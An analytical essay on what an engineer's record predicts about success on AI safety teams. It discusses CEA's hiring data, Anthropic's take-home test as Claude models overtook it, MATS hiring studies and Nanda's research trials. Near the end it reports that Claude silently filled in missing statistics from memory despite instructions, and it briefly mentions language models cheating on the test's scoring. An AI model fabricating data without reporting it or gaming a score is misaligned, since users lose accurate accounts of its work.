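FAANG experience was the only factor with an estimated odds ratio above 1 at every stage. But all the confidence intervals include 1, so none of the results were statistically significant, and the intervals for FAANG are very wide. At the first sift, the data are compatible with FAANG experience cutting the odds of passing by almost two-thirds or multiplying them by more than 14.

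The three positive estimates for FAANG experience are weak evidence. The three estimates for having been a manager were all negative, and few people would conclude that management experience makes someone a worse engineer. The FAANG estimates also draw on much of the same data. The model for the screening interview included all 85 applicants and counted those who had failed the sift as failures, so it had almost the same successes and failures as the first model. The sift shows what CEA's staff liked in an application. Only the trial task tested how well applicants could program, and it had eight successes in total, so its estimate for FAANG probably depends on one person.

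The first estimate is nearly as fragile. If five of the seven people from FAANG passed the sift, along with 43 of the other 78 applicants, the odds ratio would be (5/2) ÷ (43/35), or about 2.0, close to the published figure. If one of those five had failed, it would have been about 1.1. Charles He, a commenter on the post, similarly argued that a regression added little with so few people and that a simple count of the FAANG applicants who passed would have been better. West replied that CEA wanted to know whether it could speed up hiring by filtering applicants automatically, and that with this much data it couldn't.

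### What 85 applicants can show

West's reply is a reasonable defence of the decision. But many readers will take "not significant" to mean "no effect", and whether that is a fair reading depends on how large an effect the study could have found. Statisticians call the chance that a study will detect a real effect of a given size its power. Cohen, in *A Power Primer*, a standard reference, gives the sample sizes needed for 80% power. For a correlation *r*, tested at the 5% level, a good approximation is

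*n* = 3 + (2.80 / artanh *r*)²,

where artanh *r* is ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)). The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance in standard errors, and 0.84, the extra margin needed to clear it 80% of the time.

| True correlation | Applicants needed for 80% power | Chance of a significant result with 85 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 85 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 194 | 45% |
| 0.10 | 783 | 15% |
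| 0.06 | About 2,200 | 8% |

The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Power, Effect Size & Sample Size* gives almost the same numbers, with 82 people for a correlation of 0.30 and 781 for 0.10. A round like CEA's can therefore reliably find only correlations of about 0.30 or more. If the true correlation were 0.06, as in the workplace studies of prior experience, the analysis would miss it 92% of the time. An employer could run ten such rounds and never see a significant result. Any significant result would overstate the strength of the correlation, because with 85 people it has to reach about 0.21 to be significant, more than three times the assumed 0.06.

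The evidence on FAANG experience is weaker than the table suggests, because only seven applicants had it. Since 48 of the 85 applicants passed the sift, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would have found a significant difference only if all seven had passed. For an 80% chance of that happening, each of them would have needed a 97% chance of passing.

A correlation of 0.06 can also be important in practice, because when only seven of 85 applicants have worked at FAANG, it corresponds to a pass rate about 11 percentage points higher for them than for everyone else. Most managers would like to know about an advantage of that size, but CEA would need about 26 rounds like this one to detect it reliably. Organisations that set the same trial task could detect it sooner by pooling their results.

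The non-significant result should therefore barely change a manager's opinion of FAANG experience. CEA's data do count against a very strong effect of some of the other factors, such as years of experience, but even those intervals are wider than they look, because a range of 0.95 to 1.08 for one year becomes roughly 0.6 to 2.2 for ten. Lerner earlier found, from about 300 interviews at a payments company, that typos predicted success better than previous employers did. CEA's data show no sign of this, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

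### From coding interviews to research

None of these data test whether big-tech experience predicts research performance. In the interviewing.io studies, an interviewer supplies the problem and the candidate has about an hour to solve it, so the candidate never has to decide whether the problem is worth solving. Lerner calls the question of whether interview results predict even ordinary job performance the "holy grail" of technical recruiting. CEA gave its applicants a trial task, but it was hiring someone to build a website. More applicants would make its estimates more precise, but the estimates still wouldn't measure research performance.

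Lerner and Bergman's broad definition of a top company is another problem for an alignment team. Their list of more than 60 names includes Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firms Jane Street, Jump Trading and Two Sigma, but also Yelp, Etsy and the exercise-bike maker Peloton. The analysis counts an engineer who trained language models at OpenAI the same as one who maintained Peloton's website, though an alignment team would value their experience very differently.

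People who pass coding interviews may tend to be good engineers, and good engineers may tend to do good empirical research, but the connection weakens with each step. Suppose having worked at a famous employer has a correlation of 0.2 with coding-interview scores, and the scores have a correlation of 0.3 with performance on an alignment team. If the employer's name is informative only because it predicts the scores, its correlation with performance is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. The correlation could be higher if engineers learn something at the company that coding interviews don't test, such as how to find out why a large system is failing.

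## Anthropic's test for performance engineers

An employer can skip some of those steps by having applicants do part of the job. Anthropic has done this since early 2024 to hire performance engineers, who make its models train and run faster. More than 1,000 candidates have completed the take-home test, and dozens of them now work at the company. Tristan Hume, a lead on the performance team, designed the test and explains how it works in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, 2026). He had to redesign the test when new versions of Claude began to beat the candidates.

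### The simulated chip

In November 2023 Anthropic was spending far more on chips than before and had too few people to make good use of them. Hume posted on Twitter asking interested engineers to email, and the interviewers didn't have time to assess all the promising candidates who replied. Hume then spent two weeks building a test to find the best of them.

Candidates had four hours to speed up a program that ran correctly but slowly on an imaginary chip, which Hume simulated in software. The score was the number of clock cycles (the chip's basic units of time) that the program needed, so lower was better. The program moved a batch of items through a tree, a structure that branches at every step. At first it did one thing at a time, but the chip could apply one instruction to many numbers, run several instructions in the same cycle, and divide work among several processors. Candidates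 had to rearrange the program to use these abilities without changing its results.

The test left room for very large speedups. A guide on Mintlify, a documentation site, lists the starting program at 147,734 cycles. *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, a page by the investment firm Paradigm, describes a public leaderboard for the test, where the program puts 256 items through 16 rounds each, or 4,096 steps in all. The starting program therefore spent about 36 cycles on each step. A score of 1,790 cycles, roughly the best anyone achieved in a later two-hour version, is less than half a cycle per step.

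Hume wanted the test to resemble the job. Candidates had four hours, which gave them more time to understand the system and build debugging tools than a 50-minute interview with someone watching. The first version contained a bug that they had to find before they could start. They didn't need to know machine learning, because Hume thought people with good fundamentals could learn the specifics at work. They could use AI tools, which Anthropic normally forbids in take-home tests. The score didn't depend on any single insight, and there was more to do than even a strong candidate could finish, so luck mattered less and scores were widely spread.

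The test also gave candidates a trace of every instruction the chip carried out. Hume had earlier designed a similar tool for Jane Street that shows every function call leading up to a chosen event. In this small way, experience from quantitative finance proved useful at an AI lab, though for performance work rather than safety work.

### What a score adds to a résumé

A test score shows how an applicant recently did on the same problem as everyone else, while a past employer's name shows that a company once chose them for a different job, using methods the hiring manager usually can't see. The score can also distinguish between two engineers from the same company, whose résumés may look almost identical. Anthropic tells applicants that it cares about what they can do, "not where you learned to do it", and the test is a practical way to act on that.

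Hume found the test especially valuable for candidates with little experience on paper. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study, and their test scores gave Anthropic the confidence to hire them. Requiring five years at a well-known company would have excluded all of them. But Hume doesn't say how many graduates Anthropic hired this way or whether any performed poorly.

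Hume describes one hire in more detail. He scored far better than anyone else who had answered the Twitter post, and started work in early February 2024. He immediately began speeding up kernels, the small programs that do a chip's heavy calculation, and found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. "The test proved predictive," Hume writes. One success is weak evidence of that, particularly since Hume designed the test and knew the man's score when judging his work. Hume doesn't describe the man's background, so a résumé screen might have picked him too.

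Anthropic now has fewer openings for the graduates that the test identified well. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), a summary of the company's study of its own staff, reports that juniors fell from 27% of technical hires to 9% between early 2025 and mid-2026.

### How Claude beat two versions

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its successor, Claude Opus 4, beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started the second version of the test there. According to the Mintlify guide, the new starting program took 18,532 cycles, so candidates began with code that was already eight times as fast as the original. Hume also cut the time limit to two hours, mainly because four-hour tests were hard to schedule.

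The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached the passing mark in under an hour and stopped, having concluded, as most people do, that the speed of the chip's memory made further progress impossible. When Hume told Claude what score was achievable, it found a way around the limit. After two hours it had matched the best human result, which was set by someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

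| Model | Working time | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, in an ordinary session | About the best human score in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with improved supporting software | Many hours | 1,363 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Paradigm) | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Paradigm) | 4 hours | 999 |

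Paradigm's figures come from single runs and may vary if repeated. In January 2026 the best human score, set with unlimited time, was still well ahead of Claude's. Hume didn't publish that score, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 has beaten it.

A model can ruin a test like this even if some candidates still beat it. If everyone who would do worse than Claude submits Claude's answer, they all get the same score. If the test's validity started at 0.33, the average that Sackett and colleagues found for work samples, and scores and job performance follow a bell curve, its validity among all candidates would then fall as follows.

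| Share of candidates Claude can beat | Validity of the test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.17 |
| 99% | 0.07 |

At 99%, the test would be no better than counting years of experience. However, an employer that hires only the top few per cent loses little until Claude gets close to the hiring threshold, because it would have rejected the tied candidates anyway. This fits Hume's experience that Anthropic could still pick out the strongest people when Opus 4 was beating most candidates, but not after Opus 4.5 matched the best of them.

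A good score on the released test also no longer reveals much about the person who submits it. The blog post *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* describes an outsider's attempt using an automated search program and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Given little more than a description of the chip, the program reached 2,160 cycles in 15 rounds, slightly better than Opus 4 had managed after many hours. Some low cycle counts come from cheating. Anthropic (2026) added a warning about language models cheating to its public copy of the test, and Paradigm rejects programs that exploit the scoring system.

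### Puzzles Claude hadn't seen

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume disliked this, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI at work. Others wanted to pass only candidates who did substantially better than Claude alone. But people typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. Claude would be far ahead by then, and candidates' best strategy might have been just to watch it.

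Hume first tried a harder problem from Anthropic's own work, which involved rearranging data in a chip's memory without causing delays. Claude Opus 4.5 found a shortcut that Hume hadn't thought of. Hume blocked it, but Claude still solved the problem when given more time to think. Engineers had struggled with similar problems on many kinds of chip, so Claude had probably learned from their solutions.

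The replacement therefore uses unusual puzzles, which resemble the programming games made by the studio Zachtronics. Candidates get a tiny, awkward set of instructions and try to solve each puzzle with as few of them as possible. Hume supplied no debugging tools, so candidates must choose between adding a few print statements and spending a few minutes having an AI model build a proper debugger. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume tried on it, and colleagues confirmed that people less familiar with the puzzles than Hume could still outperform Claude.

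Because the new test has more independent parts, one lucky idea may affect the score less. But the test is less like the job, so it may predict performance less well. Hume regrets the change but argues that the puzzles simulate "novel work", meaning problems with no familiar solution. That is plausible, although people who play such games for fun may have an advantage that has little to do with making chips run faster.

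There is no public sign that later models have forced another redesign. The summary on the web page with Hume's account still mentioned three versions when Anthropic last modified the page, on 18 October 2026. The scores for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are for the original problem, not the puzzles. But Fable 5 needed 27% fewer cycles than Opus 4.5's best attempt, so a test that was only just too hard for Opus 4.5 may no longer be hard enough.

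In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026), a manager elsewhere in the company, describes dropping coding interviews that October because Claude had become better than people at the small challenges they contained. The interviews had been "a weak but useful predictor" of success on Rieseberg's teams. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's staff, found that managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) quotes a remark from that study that AI's effect on performance engineers "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". Hochstein suspects that Anthropic has no separate interview for autonomy or judgment, and tries to assess them through its usual coding and design questions.

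Hume writes that performance engineers now spend their time debugging difficult problems, designing systems, checking that those systems work correctly and simplifying Claude's code. Testing these skills objectively takes a lot of time or requires knowledge that the candidate and interviewer share.

### Scores and earlier work

Hume reports that early scores on the puzzles "correlate well with the caliber of candidates' past work". This is rare direct evidence that people with stronger engineering records do better on a test of execution skill. But Hume doesn't give the correlation, the number of candidates or a definition of calibre. The calibre of someone's past work is also a different measure from where they worked.

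A bigger problem is that Hume used the candidates' records to check the test, so it would be circular to cite the same correlation as evidence that records are informative. Records and test scores could correlate because both reflect ability to do the job, or because both reflect something less relevant, such as a fondness for clever low-level programming.

Even a strong correlation between them would reveal surprisingly little about how well the test predicts performance. If the test has a correlation *a* with the record, and the record has a correlation *b* with job performance, the test's validity can be anything in the range

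*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, that range runs from −0.68 to 0.98. If *a* rises to 0.8, it still runs from −0.33 to 0.81. The extremes are unlikely, but the agreement alone doesn't rule them out.

When the test and the record agree closely, one of them can also be redundant. For example, if a test with a validity of 0.4 and a record with a validity of 0.2 are uncorrelated, the best combination has a validity of 0.45. If their correlation is 0.5, the best combination has a validity of 0.40, so a manager who has the test score gains nothing from the record.

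The most informative candidates are therefore those with high scores and thin records, or the reverse. Anthropic hired some graduates of the first kind, and several did very well. It presumably turned away most experienced engineers with poor scores, so nobody knows how they would have performed. Hume's best evidence that the puzzles predict performance is that one of the team's most capable engineers scored higher than any candidate so far. This links a score to known performance, but for only one person, and Hume doesn't report how less capable colleagues scored.

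To find out whether the test or the applicant's record predicts job performance better, Anthropic would have to give the puzzles to all applicants, including those it would normally reject on their résumés. People who hadn't seen the scores would grade each applicant's record, with separate marks for the employer's name and for the work done there. The company would then sort applicants into four groups, by strong or weak score and strong or weak record, and hire people at random from each group, or at least offer them paid trials. After a year, managers who knew neither the scores nor the grades would rate everyone's work.

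Such a study would need about 150 hires for an 80% chance of showing that the test predicted better than the record, assuming true validities of 0.33 for the test and 0.07 for the record, and a correlation of 0.3 between the two. Anthropic has hired only dozens of people through the test so far, and nearly all of them presumably scored well.

### A goal set in advance

The study would still be about performance engineering. Some of the same skills would help an alignment team, for instance to cut a two-day run to one night. But the test, like a coding interview, gives candidates a ready-made problem, and they know from the start that the aim is to use fewer cycles or instructions. Even the job the test was designed for requires more, since the new hire is responsible for identifying problems as well as solving them, according to the advert *Performance Engineer*.

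Once somebody has set a measurable goal, Claude can do much of the remaining work. Wang, Attard and G. (2026), in *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks*, describe a project in which Claude cut the 75th-percentile loading time of Anthropic's chat page, the time within which three-quarters of page loads finish, from 3.1 seconds to 0.55. They write that Claude can speed up whatever it can measure, so they "kept finding more things to measure". In Hume's test, candidates don't have to choose what to measure because that is already set.

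Opus 4.5 stopped too early on the second version and made the decisive improvement only after Hume told it that a much better score was possible. An alignment researcher whose method has stopped improving has no one to tell her that, so she needs research taste to judge whether to continue. The puzzles require a little of this taste, when candidates decide whether a debugging tool is worth building, but a bad decision there wastes a few minutes rather than a few months.

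### Records from before and after coding agents

AI help makes an engineer's record harder to interpret, as well as her test score. Before 2024, people mostly wrote their own code, and in performance engineering they seem to have done so for longer, because Hume's first version of the test was useful until the spring of 2025. If our applicant's five years ended in late 2026, she worked largely without capable agents for roughly the first three and a half.

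Those years are better evidence that she can write and debug code herself. Agents have since multiplied the amount of code that engineers produce, so a long list of projects from 2026 may mostly show that she had good tools.

But recent work can also be more informative. If an engineer's output depends equally on her skill and on luck, such as which project she got, output has a correlation of 0.71 with skill. That correlation falls to 0.45 if agents mainly help weaker engineers and so halve the difference that skill makes, and rises to 0.89 if they multiply what good engineers can do and so double that difference.

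People at Anthropic have seen signs of both. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, co-founder Jack Clark says the company is hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". But Rieseberg has seen fairly new engineers overtake colleagues who had been around much longer and were probably better coders. Clark was talking about researchers who once needed large teams to run their experiments, while Rieseberg emphasises the declining value of knowing many frameworks and libraries. Neither offers measurements, but both could be right if long experience is now valuable mainly for the judgment it teaches.

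The value of an employer's name as evidence also depends on when the company hired her. In 2021, no model could have passed a company's coding interviews for our applicant. If the company was still using the same interviews in 2026, particularly remotely, it may have been partly measuring Claude's ability. Her early years are therefore better evidence of selection and unaided skill, while her recent years are closer to the job she would be doing. A manager could ask her about a difficult bug she found in 2022 and about plausible agent-written code she refused to merge in 2026.

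## What safety organisations told interviewers they look for

MATS has published two interview studies on how people in the field choose staff. In early 2024, yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for an update. Both studies report what people said they wanted, without following new staff to see how they performed.

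### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

From the 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues described three types of people. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda and use each result to choose the next experiment. The main example is Ethan Perez, whose guide for collaborators also stresses speed. Connectors create new agendas by linking theories about the dangers of AI to experiments. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators. These types are loose, and experienced people often fit more than one.

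Choosing the next experiment takes some research taste. Experienced iterators make firm predictions about how an experiment will turn out, and already know what they will run next when computing power becomes available. Beginners may work on something just because they have heard it is useful.

Safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted experienced iterators with a strong machine-learning background, because they had a long backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also ranked iterators first, ahead of machine-learning engineers. Most of these organisations had formed around one connector's ideas and had little need for another. Organisations with 10–30 staff most wanted amplifiers, because they needed people to manage their growing teams. Academics mainly wanted iterators but valued connectors more than the companies did. Funders of independent researchers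 preferred proposals within a few promising directions to many new agendas.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected in the comments that managers were the team's most important hires, and that the study undervalued research engineers. A co-author replied that each manager lets a team add five to ten more iterators, so a team can value managers highly and still need fewer of them than iterators. The co-author also considered research engineering largely a job for iterators.

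Neither study matched the types to particular employers, but the work that engineers do in each industry suggests how they compare.

| Type | Big-tech record | AI-lab record | Quant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Good evidence of fast, reliable coding, but often none of running experiments on models | The closest match, though someone else may have designed the experiments | Good evidence of testing many ideas and dropping failures, but often none of work with language models |
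| Connector | Almost no evidence | Little, unless she proposed new research directions | Little, because her hypotheses were about markets |
| Amplifier | Good evidence if she has managed or mentored engineers | The same, with more knowledge of the research | Some evidence if she has led other researchers |

According to yams and colleagues, iterators had "almost universally" proved themselves in another field first, often as fast engineers in industry or academia. This is encouraging for our applicant, but it describes only people who succeeded. Most people with strong engineering records could still make poor iterators. Iterators from outside the field can also need six months or more of further training, according to the same study.

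Connectors are much harder to identify. Most interviewees who discussed this trusted only long conversations with several experts, usually over several weeks. A few thought general intelligence or a score on a standard programming test would be enough. If the majority are right, five years of engineering work will not show whether our applicant is a connector.

Her chances as an amplifier depend on whether she has managed people. Organisations often hired amplifiers with little AI safety experience and were pleased with them. Several growing organisations thought that people with strong research taste tended to be worse at compromise. This could be another case of Berkson's paradox, if these organisations consider only people who have good research taste or are easy to work with.

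### Endorsements and the shortage of supervisors

In late 2025 the main complaint MATS heard was a shortage of supervisors. Many talented junior researchers were entering the field, but each senior researcher can mentor only a few well. Organisations therefore looked for people who could work with little supervision from the start. They also felt they could not risk hiring mistakes, so they relied most on direct experience of working with the candidate or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Either counted for more than credentials, interviews or publications.

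Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, gave a similar account in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said that fast-growing organisations ask whether a new person is good enough to justify the extra work for managers and can soon manage others. Kidd believed that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had overseen as many as 18 people directly.

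When supervisors are scarce, an informative record may not be enough on its own to justify hiring someone. Suppose, as an invented example, that one applicant in five would succeed, and that successful applicants are twice as likely as the others to have a big-tech record and six times as likely to have a trusted colleague's endorsement. An applicant known only to have the big-tech record then has a 33% chance of success, and one known only to have the endorsement has a 60% chance. If a bad hire does a third as much harm as a good hire does good, the organisation should hire anyone with more than a 25% chance of success, so either signal is enough. If supervisors are so scarce that a bad hire does twice as much harm as a good hire does good, the threshold rises to 67%, and neither signal is enough alone.

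| What the organisation knows | Chance of success | Hire if the threshold is 25%? | Hire if the threshold is 67%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a record nor an endorsement considered | 20% | No | No |
| Big-tech record | 33% | Yes | No |
| Endorsement | 60% | Yes | No |
| Both | 75% | Yes | Yes |

The last row assumes that the two signals are independent among successful applicants and also among unsuccessful ones. When hiring mistakes do a lot of harm, our applicant's record isn't enough to get her hired by itself, but it can make the difference if someone also vouches for her.

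An endorsement can also describe what a résumé leaves out. Someone who has worked with a candidate knows whether she thought of the experiments or only ran them, and how long she persisted with a bad idea. MATS relayed a suggestion that mentors write structured evaluations that judge research taste, execution speed, communication and independence separately. Ordinary academic references were little help because, in one interviewee's words, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

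Praise from our applicant's big-tech manager may have the same problem, since a safety organisation can't tell how freely that manager gives it. A former colleague who now works in AI safety would make a better referee. Engineers at AI labs probably know more such people than most big-tech engineers do, and quants whose colleagues have moved to Anthropic may know some too. Applicants from some employers can therefore have better access to safety jobs even if their work there taught them nothing relevant.

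But nobody has shown that endorsed candidates do better work. MATS also has an interest in the finding, because its fellowship gives people the chance to earn endorsements. Organisations may rely on endorsements partly because they can't interpret other evidence. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. It reports that three organisations struggled to interpret credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that mostly tested familiarity with the community, such as its events and vocabulary.

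One organisation in the same interviews learned something from work trials that it couldn't see in résumés. In trials for non-engineering jobs, candidates with strong records in operations were "surprisingly underperformant", while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled.

### Research and implementation

How much industry experience counts at the leading AI companies depends on whether the job is in safety research or in implementation, which means building safety techniques into products. MATS reports that people can't study implementation outside the companies, so outsiders can't prove themselves by publishing research on it. The nearest substitute is years of experience with large production systems.

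Implementation and research also call for different coding habits. Interviewees said that candidates often could not adapt their code to different time horizons. Big tech mostly teaches people to write code that lasts, so a long record there is better evidence of skill at implementation than at research.

The companies fill implementation jobs largely with their own engineers, who already know the systems and standards. An outside engineer's experience therefore counts most in the jobs that are hardest to get from outside. She might do better to join one of these companies as an ordinary engineer and move to safety work later, although MATS gives no figures for how many people do this. An engineer already at an AI lab has a clear advantage for these jobs at that lab, but would lose some of it by moving to another. A quant who has built fast, reliable trading systems has some of the right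 skills, but would also be new to the company's code.

The companies do consider outsiders for safety research, particularly people with specific expertise, such as evaluating language models, or a strong commitment to the mission. An industry record still helps to show that these candidates can run experiments, but the companies weigh it against direct evidence of research. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that people who arrive at MATS with research experience do "so much better on average" than those with less. This is a rare statement about how people performed rather than whom organisations prefer, but Kidd gave no figures and didn't say how engineers from industry had done.

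### Senior engineers and AI tools

Interviewees told MATS that senior engineers use AI tools far more effectively than juniors do. A senior engineer notices when an agent has designed something badly and tells it what to change, while juniors often accept its output and build tangled code that someone must later rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years, automation would reduce their need for junior people to carry out technical work and lead them to place more value on research taste, strategic judgment and the ability to direct AI systems.

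If they are right, automation will make a long engineering record worth more and a short one worth less. Someone who has been an engineer for ten years has probably seen designs fail long after they seemed to work, and can recognise the same mistakes in an agent's code. An engineer with 18 months' experience has mostly implemented other people's designs, which agents can now do, though her record keeps some value because a selective company chose her. Our applicant's five years fall between the two, and their value depends on how often she had to review other people's code or deal with the results of her own decisions.

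In *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, The Transcript Desk's transcript of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast from June 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, described asking Claude to download official statistics. Claude couldn't get the figures from before 2019, so it filled them in from memory without reporting the problem, even though McCrory had told it several times not to do this. Someone who didn't know what the results should look like might have missed the error, but a quant who has spent years looking for errors in price data might well have caught it, even with no experience of AI safety.

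The evidence so far suggests the opposite. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises earlier studies, including field experiments in which AI tools raised software developers' output by 26% on average, with larger gains for those with shorter tenure. In another study, customer-support workers became 14–15% more productive on average, and novices 34%. However, all these studies covered tools that complete code or answer questions, not agents that carry out whole tasks. Juniors' output could also rise more while more of their code needs rewriting, so these studies don't refute the interviewees.

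The interviewees' impressions are weak evidence too. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that opinions about productivity were more favourable than objective or statistically tested results. Managers may be similarly mistaken about who benefits most. Experience isn't always an advantage. One senior engineer interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (2026) said some seniors were worse at directing AI models than juniors who had used such models since the start of their careers. Kidd also thought young people had a strong chance of being particularly good with the newest tools.

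Jack Clark told Odd Lots that Anthropic's hiring had become a "barbell", with more senior people at one end and early-career people who are fluent with AI at the other, though some teams were hiring slightly fewer young people than before. By this account, an engineer with a few years' experience and only average skill with AI agents is in the weakest position.

Clark also explained why research taste still matters when agents do the experiments. A safety researcher can get good results by giving nine Claude agents different areas to pursue, but without that direction the agents tend to produce formulaic, boring research. A long engineering record like our applicant's is weaker evidence of research taste than of engineering judgment, because recognising bad code is a different skill from recognising that a well-written experiment answers an unimportant question. Automation could therefore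 make her engineering judgment more valuable while also making research taste a larger part of the job.

### Other surveys and the job adverts

Thirty-eight leaders in AI safety described their hiring needs in 2025 for 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*. Several said that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI for many jobs from a short course or fellowship. They made an exception for technical AI research, so this advice doesn't cover the posts our applicant wants. Respondents recommended start-ups for gaining engineering experience and learning to move fast, and strongly advised people to publish their work.

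The people respondents found hardest to hire included chiefs of staff, people with policy experience and Mandarin speakers, but not engineers. Good engineers may have been easier to find, or few of the 38 respondents may have been looking for them. Either way, the survey is not evidence that the whole field was as short of engineers in 2025 as Anthropic was in 2021.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* comes closer to endorsing our applicant's record. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gives big tech and fast-moving start-ups as examples of places where an engineer could have shown that she writes good code under pressure. It also says she should be able to turn vague requirements into working systems and help a junior colleague with a difficult bug. For research leads, it asks for publications, collaborations and good research questions. BlueDot built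 these profiles by combining several organisations' needs, and calls them illustrative. BlueDot also has a reason to emphasise motivation, since the article ends by recommending its own course as a way to show it.

The *Senior Research Engineer* advert from FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, fits BlueDot's description of an engineer. FAR.AI invites experienced software engineers to move into safety research and accepts past jobs or open-source work as evidence of their skill. It doesn't ask for publications, but it expects candidates to have mentored other engineers or scientists, which makes sense if supervisors are scarce. Applicants also take a 72-minute programming test and normally complete a paid work trial of one to two weeks.

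Job adverts offer a broader check on the interviews. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) covers AI safety and security vacancies posted on 80,000 Hours' job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board labels each vacancy with its main skills. Of the 645 vacancies at AI companies, 239 have the research label, and 111 of those (46%) also have the software-engineering label. At non-governmental organisations, only 43 of 205 research vacancies (21%) have both labels. This difference fits the high standard of software engineering that the companies described in 2024, though it arises partly because many of the non-governmental organisations' research jobs are in policy.

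The companies list information security in 49% of their advertised vacancies, more often than either software engineering or research, though the MATS studies barely discuss it. If our applicant spent her five years protecting a large company's systems, she may be more useful to an AI company in security than as a novice alignment researcher. But the job board doesn't list every vacancy, and employers may fill senior posts privately.

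### Whether the 2024 findings held up

A commenter on the later study asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report had held up, worrying that people might prepare for connector or amplifier jobs that never appeared. MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked, but called the earlier findings "directionally correct, but subject to change". It said the three types still seemed sound, though the emphasis was shifting. According to MATS, labs still wanted iterators but expected AI to replace much of their work within a few years. Labs were starting to look for people who were a mixture of iterator and connector, or at least for iterators with "extreme research taste".

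That is a fair impression, but comparing the two studies can't confirm it. The interviewees may not have been the same people, and the later study also covered policy and governance. Teichman described its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The 2024 report would also be hard to score as a forecast, because its interviewees disagreed about what the field would need.

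Predictions from within MATS have also differed. Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. Kidd, who advised Teichman on the study, told The Cognitive Revolution that amplifiers would probably be the most sought-after type within a year or two. Demand for both could rise, but the first forecast is a reason to develop a new research agenda, while the second is a reason to learn to manage people.

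Existing organisations may be a poor guide to how many connectors are needed, because a connector with a good new agenda may start an organisation instead of joining one, and so never appear in an employer's hiring plans. One reader of the 2024 study compared asking them to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The prediction about connectors runs until late 2027, when MATS could test it by asking the same organisations how many connectors they had hired and counting the new organisations that connectors had founded.

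## Testing judgment about research directions

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has mentored about 60 MATS fellows so far, according to his page on the MATS site. He chooses them mainly by having them do a short piece of research, so applicants don't need a famous employer or an endorsement.

For the round that closed in August 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they chose, then sent Nanda a write-up. They could take up to two more hours to write a summary, and could study the field for as long as they liked beforehand. About 32 went on to five weeks of paid online work, ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs. The sprint largely decided which eight or so stayed for 12 weeks of supervised research. The next round, announced in DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), again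 offered the five-week phase to about 32 people.

Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. He looks for clear writing, technical skill, scepticism, truth-seeking, pragmatism and research taste.

Suppose our applicant wants to know whether a model can tell that a question contains a false assumption. By the sixth hour she has trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, and it identifies such questions 94% of the time. So far she has mostly shown execution skill, apart from her choice of question. Then she notices that the questions with false assumptions tend to be longer, and finds that length alone identifies 91% of them. When she compares only questions of equal length, the classifier is right 58% of the time, barely better than guessing. She has six hours left and must decide whether to rescue the idea or ask a different question. Her doubts about the 94%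 and her next decision show taste. An applicant with less taste, even one who wrote better code, would have reported the 94% without checking whether length explained it.

The project is a limited test of research judgment. Nanda publishes a long list of suggested problems, and picking one of them reveals less about an applicant's judgment than thinking of one. He also encourages applicants to use AI for coding, so a weak programmer can get further than on an ordinary coding test. Abandoning an idea after six hours is also much easier than abandoning one after three months. Nanda calls his own assessments very noisy.

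Nanda's last four cohorts before that round had 33 fellows, including five former software engineers and two quant traders. The largest groups were current or recent machine-learning PhD students, with nine fellows, and undergraduates, with seven. Nearly all fellows in recent cohorts have published at least one conference paper as joint first author. Five of the eight fellows in a 2025 cohort had done almost no interpretability before, and Nanda thought they were doing fantastically.

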